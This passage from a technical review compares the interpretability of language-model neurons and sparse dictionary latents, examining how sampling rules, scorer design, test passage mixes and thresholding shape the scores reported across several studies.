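By these figures, neurons are either half or twice as interpretable as latents. Five latents are a tiny sample, but a larger one would not fix the comparison, because several features of Transluce's procedure raise its scores regardless of how interpretable the neurons are.

Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and divided them into three equal parts. The explainer read 10 to 20 of the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron in one part. The researchers tested the scorer on the top 20 from another part, plus five random excerpts. Each part holds at least 333,000 excerpts, so the top 20 are at most 0.006 per cent of it. These 20 also lie further out in the tail of the neuron's activations than the top 20 on a typical Neuronpedia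 page, which come from a few million tokens.

How descriptions are selected also affects the scores. For each neuron, the system wrote 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulation score. In one published example, five candidates for the same neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which the others omitted or only partly covered. Choosing one of the five at random would give an average score of 0.25. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of candidates along a nearly perfect power law, so a catalogue's average score depends partly on how many candidates its makers generated.

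The scorer was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the team had trained to predict neuron activations from descriptions. Its training excerpts had the same mix as the test, with 20 top texts and five random ones. It may therefore have learned how neurons usually behave in such a mix, information that a general-purpose model would lack.

The catalogue also separates each neuron's positive and negative activations, as Shabalin and Piotrowski later did. One neuron activates most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and most negatively on places in the American Pacific Northwest.

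Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not cover weaker activations. They had seen cases where the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on a neuron's lower activation quantiles, and they planned to extend the descriptions to that range. A description can therefore score highly on the top excerpts without contradicting what Bricken and colleagues found about neurons' weaker activations.

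Neuronpedia's side of the comparison is harder to specify because its pages differ in corpus and sequence length and its records are incomplete, as Chen found with its fuzzing tests. The quality of its descriptions also affects the comparison. Combining Puri and colleagues' neuron descriptions with Neuronpedia's latent descriptions, instead of using Puri and colleagues' for both, would have widened the neurons' lead in clarity from 0.10 to 0.24, even with the same neurons and latents.

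Golimblevskaia and colleagues prefer different sampling rules for neurons and latents, and a project that describes only one kind of unit also has no reason to depart from advice like this. Choi and colleagues say that their method works for latents as well as neurons, and they planned to release their explainer and scorer, which would let others describe both kinds of unit in the same way. However, the explainer and scorer were trained on neurons, so they would need retraining on a mixture of units to make the comparison fair to latents.

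## Later comparisons under shared or varied sampling

The comparisons of 2023 and 2024 compared sparse latents with untreated neurons, which fire far more often. Paulo and colleagues reduced this difference by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token, and they used the same corpus, window length, explainer and scorer for latents and neurons. Ye and colleagues took much the same approach with a different pipeline and got nearly the opposite result. Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested both kinds of unit under two sampling rules, with the same judge, text and question throughout.

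### Latents and thresholded neurons in one pipeline

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' median scores. They come from the standard test, whose activating windows cover all ten deciles.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents (residual stream) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
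| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents (residual stream) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dictionary with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On Gemma, the larger dictionary leads the top-32 neurons by 0.14 in fuzzing and 0.15 in detection. On Llama, the residual-stream dictionary leads by 0.26 and 0.30. When the same researchers gave the explainer windows from the whole activation range instead of the strongest ones, the latents' medians moved by only 0.04 and 0.02. The groups also overlap little. In detection on Gemma, the neurons' upper quartile is 0.64 and the latents' lower quartile is 0.63, so about three quarters of the neurons score below about three quarters of the latents.

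Some of the gap comes from the choice of dictionary. The Llama dictionary trained on the MLP is the fairer match for MLP neurons, and its detection score is 0.04 lower than that of the residual-stream dictionary. On Gemma, the smaller dictionary also scores 0.04 lower than the larger one. Each of these choices affects the score about as much as the explainer's sampling rule does, but even together they would leave neurons scoring well below latents. The paper doesn't report which layers the neurons come from, which could affect the comparison slightly, since latents in the earliest layers of Gemma score lower than those in later ones.

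The remaining difference in firing rate probably doesn't explain the gap either. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so when only the top 32 are kept for each token, a neuron fires on 0.22 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 per cent for a latent in the larger dictionary. Matching that rate would require keeping only three to seven neurons per token. An eightfold cut, from 256 neurons to 32, raised the median detection score by 0.02. If another eightfold cut had the same effect, the score would reach 0.61, still far below 0.74. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but the effect would have to be much larger to close the gap.

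The Llama neurons' scores are suspiciously low. They are about the same as those of a dictionary with random weights, and their detection score is only 0.02 higher than that of random descriptions. Taken at face value, this means that descriptions of a typical Llama neuron give almost no information about where it fires. It could also mean that this pipeline is bad at describing neurons. Both Gemma and Llama have gated neurons, whose strong positive and negative activations tend to have different causes, and Paulo and colleagues describe no step that separates the two kinds of activation.

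The explainer's sampling rule could also matter more for neurons than it did for latents. The explainer described the latent about food far better from its strongest windows than from windows across the whole range. If many neurons behave the same way, giving the explainer only their strongest activations might close much of the gap between neurons and latents, even on the same test windows.

### A benchmark on which neurons nearly draw level

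Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a public suite of automated tests for dictionaries, and treated each MLP layer as if it were a dictionary. The suite's test of descriptions gave these average scores for a middle layer of each model:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
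| All neurons, untreated | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons in a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The thresholded neurons score only 0.01 below the autoencoder in both models, and the untreated neurons score 0.07 below it. The paper gives each average an uncertainty of about 0.27, described as two standard errors, although a figure that large may be the spread between individual units. Either way, a difference of 0.01 is negligible. Ye and colleagues still report that the autoencoders scored slightly but consistently higher, and they count this among the few advantages they found for dictionaries.

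On Gemma, untreated neurons score about 30 per cent of the way from the random model to the autoencoder, and thresholded neurons score 90 per cent of the way. The second figure is probably too high, because the random model's neurons were not thresholded, and making them sparser might have raised their scores too.

In seven Pythia models of different sizes, thresholding clearly raised the score only in the smallest, from 0.727 to 0.766, and changed it by less than 0.01 in the other six. Pythia's neurons are not gated, so the gain of about 0.06 in Gemma and Llama may be related to gating, but the paper doesn't test this.

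In a separate experiment on Gemma, Ye and colleagues varied $k$, the number of neurons they kept at each token. Their results suggest that the description score can fall as $k$ rises and weaker activations are included. They attribute the fall to higher sparsity, but a higher $k$ makes the code less sparse. The fall agrees with the low score of untreated neurons and with the drop that Paulo and colleagues found between 32 and 256 neurons.

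### Two activating passages out of fourteen

According to Ye and colleagues, the SAEBench test uses 2 million tokens from the copyright-free version of the Pile. GPT-4o writes a description from passages that list each token's activation. It then receives 14 new passages, two of which activate the unit, and labels each one as activating or not. The score is the share it labels correctly. They don't specify whether the two activating passages come from the top of the unit's activation range or from all of it. If they come from the top, the test doesn't measure how well the description fits weaker activations.

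The proportions matter even if the two passages come from the whole range. With recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the expected scores in the two studies are

$$\text{Paulo and colleagues: } \frac{R+(1-F)}{2}, \qquad \text{SAEBench: } \frac{R+6(1-F)}{7}.$$

Recognising activating text makes up half of the detection score and a seventh of the SAEBench score. If the descriptions of neurons and latents caused equally many false alarms and differed only in recall, the detection gap of 0.26 between Llama's MLP latents and its neurons would shrink to 0.07 on SAEBench. This happens to be the gap that Ye and colleagues found for untreated neurons.

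A scorer that rejected every passage would get 12 of 14 right, or 0.86, higher than any average in the SAEBench table. At the autoencoder's average of 0.782 on Gemma, GPT-4o mislabelled about three passages per unit. At most two of those errors can be missed firings, so at least one was a false alarm. For untreated neurons, it made about four errors per unit, at least two of them false alarms. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a description is too broad, and a neuron loses few points if its weaker activations don't fit its description.

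### What people made of the strongest activations

In Ye and colleagues' study, the researcher who guessed the origins of Gemma 2 2B units also judged how interpretable each unit was. The researcher based this judgment on the ten texts that activated the unit most strongly in 200 million tokens of OpenWebText. A unit counted as superficial if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and as conceptual if it responded to something broader, such as a topic.

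| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

With 50 units per source, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about nine units. The autoencoder's 15 interpretable latents are therefore not meaningfully different from the 14 untreated neurons or the 18 thresholded ones. The transcoder's 27 are clearly more than the 14 untreated neurons, but their lead over the 18 thresholded ones is borderline. Most of the transcoder's advantage comes from superficial latents, the kind that also raised automated scores for Bricken and colleagues' dictionary with shuffled weights.

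The test covers a tiny part of each unit's activity. A top-10 neuron in this layer fires on about 0.1 per cent of tokens, or roughly 200,000 times in this corpus, so the ten texts show only its strongest 0.005 per cent. Thresholding rarely changes which texts those are, although it removes weak activations elsewhere in them. Bricken and colleagues' annotator, who rated examples from the whole activation range, found latents far clearer than neurons. The two results are compatible if neurons are about as clear as latents at their strongest activations and much less clear at weaker ones. However, the models and dictionaries also differ.

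### Other differences between the two studies

Paulo and colleagues differed from Ye and colleagues in many choices besides sampling, so sampling alone may not explain their disagreement.

| | Paulo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main comparison | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 to 262,000 | 16,000 or 32,000 |
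| Site of the dictionary | mostly residual stream | MLP output |
| Neurons kept per token | 32 or 256 | 10 |
| Average firing rate on Gemma, latents | 0.02 to 0.05% (larger dictionary) | about 0.6% |
| Average firing rate on Gemma, neurons | 0.22% (top 32) | 0.1% (top 10) |
| Explainer and scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| Text | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 | 2 million tokens of the Pile |
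| Test windows | 100 activating, 100 not | 2 activating, 12 not |
| Summary | median | mean |

In the larger Gemma dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested, latents fire several times less often than the top-32 neurons. But in the autoencoders that Ye and colleagues used, about 100 of 16,384 latents are active per token, so a latent fires five or six times as often as a top-10 neuron. Any rule that draws from a unit's whole retained range would therefore cover a narrower, stronger part of the neurons' activity in the second study. Wide dictionaries also tend to score higher than narrow ones, so the sampling and the second study's narrower dictionary would both shift the comparison in the neurons' favour.

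Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons score close to random descriptions in one and almost as high as latents in the other, so a difference in models can't explain that gap. The choice of explainer and scorer probably doesn't explain it either, at least judging by results for latents. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer, compared with 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Claude as the scorer, the median was 0.72. Their results on corpora suggest that the choice of text also matters little.

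The most likely causes are the number of neurons kept per token, the mix of test passages, and the width of the dictionaries. Each either favors neurons in the second study or makes a difference harder to detect. Neither study varied the mix of test passages, so the contribution of each factor is unknown. Researchers could investigate this by scoring the same Llama neurons at $k=10$ and $k=32$ on both kinds of test, with one dictionary for comparison.

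### The same test under two sampling rules

Shabalin and Piotrowski started from this disagreement and from a finding by Arora and colleagues (2026) that researchers can sometimes trace sparse circuits directly through neurons. Their test, which they call a sort evaluation, uses no descriptions. They took it from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes.

In each trial, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads ten windows that activate one unit and ten that activate another. It then reads a query window and decides which of the two units that window belongs to. Guessing would be right half the time. Each window has up to 40 tokens around the unit's peak activation, and each setting has 500 trials. Shabalin and Piotrowski recorded activations over 10 million tokens of the SmolLM2 training text, in sequences of 128, and drew the windows for both neurons and latents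 from this recording. They split each neuron into a positive and a negative unit and applied top-k thresholding.

They chose the ten windows either by top sampling or by quantile sampling, which takes one window from each decile. The value of $k$ matters only for quantile sampling, because any reasonable threshold keeps a neuron's ten strongest activations.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as high as transcoder latents with top sampling but fell noticeably behind with quantile sampling as $k$ increased. The paper plots the accuracies for each $k$ but doesn't give the values, so the size of the gap is hard to state exactly. With 500 trials per setting and an accuracy near 90 per cent, chance could produce a difference of three or four points between two settings, so neurons and latents could differ by that much under top sampling despite their similar scores.

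This comparison of neurons and dictionaries comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the sampling rule. The judge, text, model and question stay the same, and the neurons' standing changes when the windows change. The result also suggests how Paulo and colleagues and the annotator in Ye and colleagues' study could both be right, since the first test covered every decile and the second covered only the top.

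Top sampling still covers a different share of activity from one unit to another. With $k=64$, the ten strongest windows are the top 0.03 per cent of firings for an average sign-split neuron in this layer, and the top 0.4 per cent for an average active latent in the sparser of two public transcoders. If strong activations are clearer than weak ones, as several studies have found, top sampling gives neurons a slight advantage.

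### Where the query comes from

The paper describes the query as a held-out window from one of the two units but doesn't specify which part of the activation range it comes from. Under quantile sampling, that part affects how to interpret the neurons' lower accuracy.

If the query comes from the same range as the other windows, it is often a weak activation, and the result means that neurons' weaker activations are harder to assign to the right neuron. If the query is always a strong activation, the result depends on the ten displayed windows, because only one of them would come from the unit's strongest tenth and the other nine might have little in common with the query. Under both readings, the neuron's weak and strong activations differ more than a latent's do, but only under the first has the judge failed on the weak activations themselves. In the researchers' test with groups of passages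 from a single neuron, the query and the displayed windows both come from the strongest activations in a group, which makes the first reading somewhat more likely for the main test too.

### How many meanings the judge would notice

The sort evaluation is lenient towards units with a few meanings. Suppose a unit has $m$ equally common meanings and the judge recognises the query whenever at least one of the ten windows has the same meaning. Otherwise it guesses. If the other unit has nothing in common with the query, the judge's accuracy is

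$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{10}.$$

| Meanings | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 99.95% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 16 | 74% |

A neuron with four meanings would score almost as high as a latent with one, so the tie under top sampling doesn't establish that neurons have a single meaning, even at their strongest activations. For the same reason, a noticeable drop under quantile sampling suggests either many meanings or many weak activations in which the judge could find no pattern.

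The difficulty also depends on how the units are paired. If one unit fires on closing brackets and the other on the names of months, a judge can sort the query correctly with only a rough idea of either. A pair of latents for rising and falling prices would be much harder. Pairing matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary contains more close neighbours, which random pairs will seldom include.

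Leaving out the written description removes the explainer's mistakes, but the result then doesn't carry over directly to detection scores. A judge with ten examples can match a query to the most similar one, while an explainer has to find what all the examples have in common and describe it in a sentence. The explainer may fail at this for a unit that the judge sorts easily. Neurons could therefore tie with latents in the sort evaluation and still get worse descriptions from the same top windows.

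Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a language model ranked latents in much the same order as human judges but usually gave them lower scores. Nobody has checked whether the same holds for neurons. A model like Haiku may have more trouble than a careful person interpreting neurons' weaker activations.

### Tests on labelled text

Labelled text can be used to compare units without relying on their top or quantile windows. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and programming code. For each task, they picked the single unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They then used new text to measure its AUC, the chance that the unit ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight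 models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

The transcoders did better on common two-word phrases such as "social security". The researchers tested 1,500 of these phrases against text in which only one of the two words appeared. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best transcoder latent averaged 0.96 to 0.99.

They then looked up the passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This passage contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the latents and for none of the neurons. An explainer given only the neurons' strongest windows would probably never have mentioned the phrases, although the neurons distinguished them fairly well. A high score on labelled text therefore doesn't mean that a neuron represents the concept. The neuron may respond only somewhat more to the concept than to the alternatives in the test,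 and respond most strongly to something else.

The transcoder's success with phrases depends on how researchers train it. In Qwen 3 4B, the passage that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the phrase in 21.7 per cent of cases for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, and in 2.6 per cent for an ordinary one. The two transcoders had similar AUCs.

### Latents that copy a neuron

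Shabalin and Piotrowski use the term "neuron feature" for a transcoder latent that closely copies a single neuron. The latent's input and output directions must both match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 9 per cent of the latents in the sparser public transcoder pass the lower threshold, and they account for 64 per cent of all firings. In a comparable layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, such latents make up 37 per cent of the dictionary and 83 per cent of firings. They are much less common in early layers.

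These latents can help test what sparsity adds. A neuron and its copy respond to almost the same direction, so most of the difference in their scores should come from where each one cuts off weak activations. The copy typically fires about a third as often as the thresholded neuron. If it keeps only the strongest third of the neuron's firings, a quantile sample of ten windows for the neuron would include six or seven from activations too weak for the copy. The judge would then see mostly different evidence for the two, even though they were sampled by the same rule and have nearly the same direction.

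The copies tend to fire where the neuron is strong. In a sample of pairs from seven layers, the typical neuron's activation predicted whether its paired latent fired with an AUC of 0.977. In layers 20 to 33, the typical AUC was at least 0.98. The pairs were selected only for similar output directions, and 29 per cent had an AUC below 0.7. However, a copy differs from its neuron by more than a stricter threshold. When a copy is the 32nd most active latent at a token, its neuron typically ranks about 250th among the layer's neurons, so top-k thresholding at 32 or 64 would have set that neuron to zero.

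One example suggests that a stricter cut-off isn't always enough. The neuron that responds to "red", "transparent" and other words has a copy in the public transcoder with a similar mix of meanings. In a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, two latents have only "red" among their strongest activations. Their output directions are roughly combinations of this neuron and others that respond to colour words or to similar-looking word fragments. A combination of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one of these latents, compared with 0.73 for the original neuron alone. Combining neurons separated the meanings here, but this is a single case, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as preliminary.

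Latents may also seem more interpretable than neurons partly because a narrow transcoder copies the clearer neurons and leaves out the rest, whereas an average over neurons includes them all. In Gemma 2 2B, Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of neurons with those of a transcoder's 16,384 latents. An annotator found a clear pattern in 23 of 50 neurons with a near-identical latent, but in only 9 of 50 neurons with no similar latent. This selection should matter less in wide dictionaries, since transcoders with 256,000 latents had a match for 93 per cent of neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

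The copies also affect what an average over latents measures. If researchers pick latents at random from the public transcoder for layer 22, about one in ten will be a copy of a neuron, although the copies produce most of the activity. Weighting latents by firing rate, as Smith and colleagues recommend, would bring the dictionary's score much closer to that of its neuron copies, which could raise or lower it depending on how interpretable the copies are.

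Many of the other latents are also specific to one training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had 256,000 latents, of which about 20,000 had a close match in the other, and more than half of those were neuron copies. With another training method, about 67,000 had a match, and most of those were not copies. An average score may still be stable across runs, but retraining the dictionary would change most of the latents it covers.

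One could measure the effect of sparsity directly by running the sort evaluation on matched pairs, testing each neuron once at its usual threshold and once at a threshold that makes it fire as often as its copy. If the neuron scored as well as its copy at the stricter threshold, the threshold would explain the copy's advantage. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no sort scores for matched pairs, and the accuracies they plot for neurons and transcoder latents come from one layer of one model.
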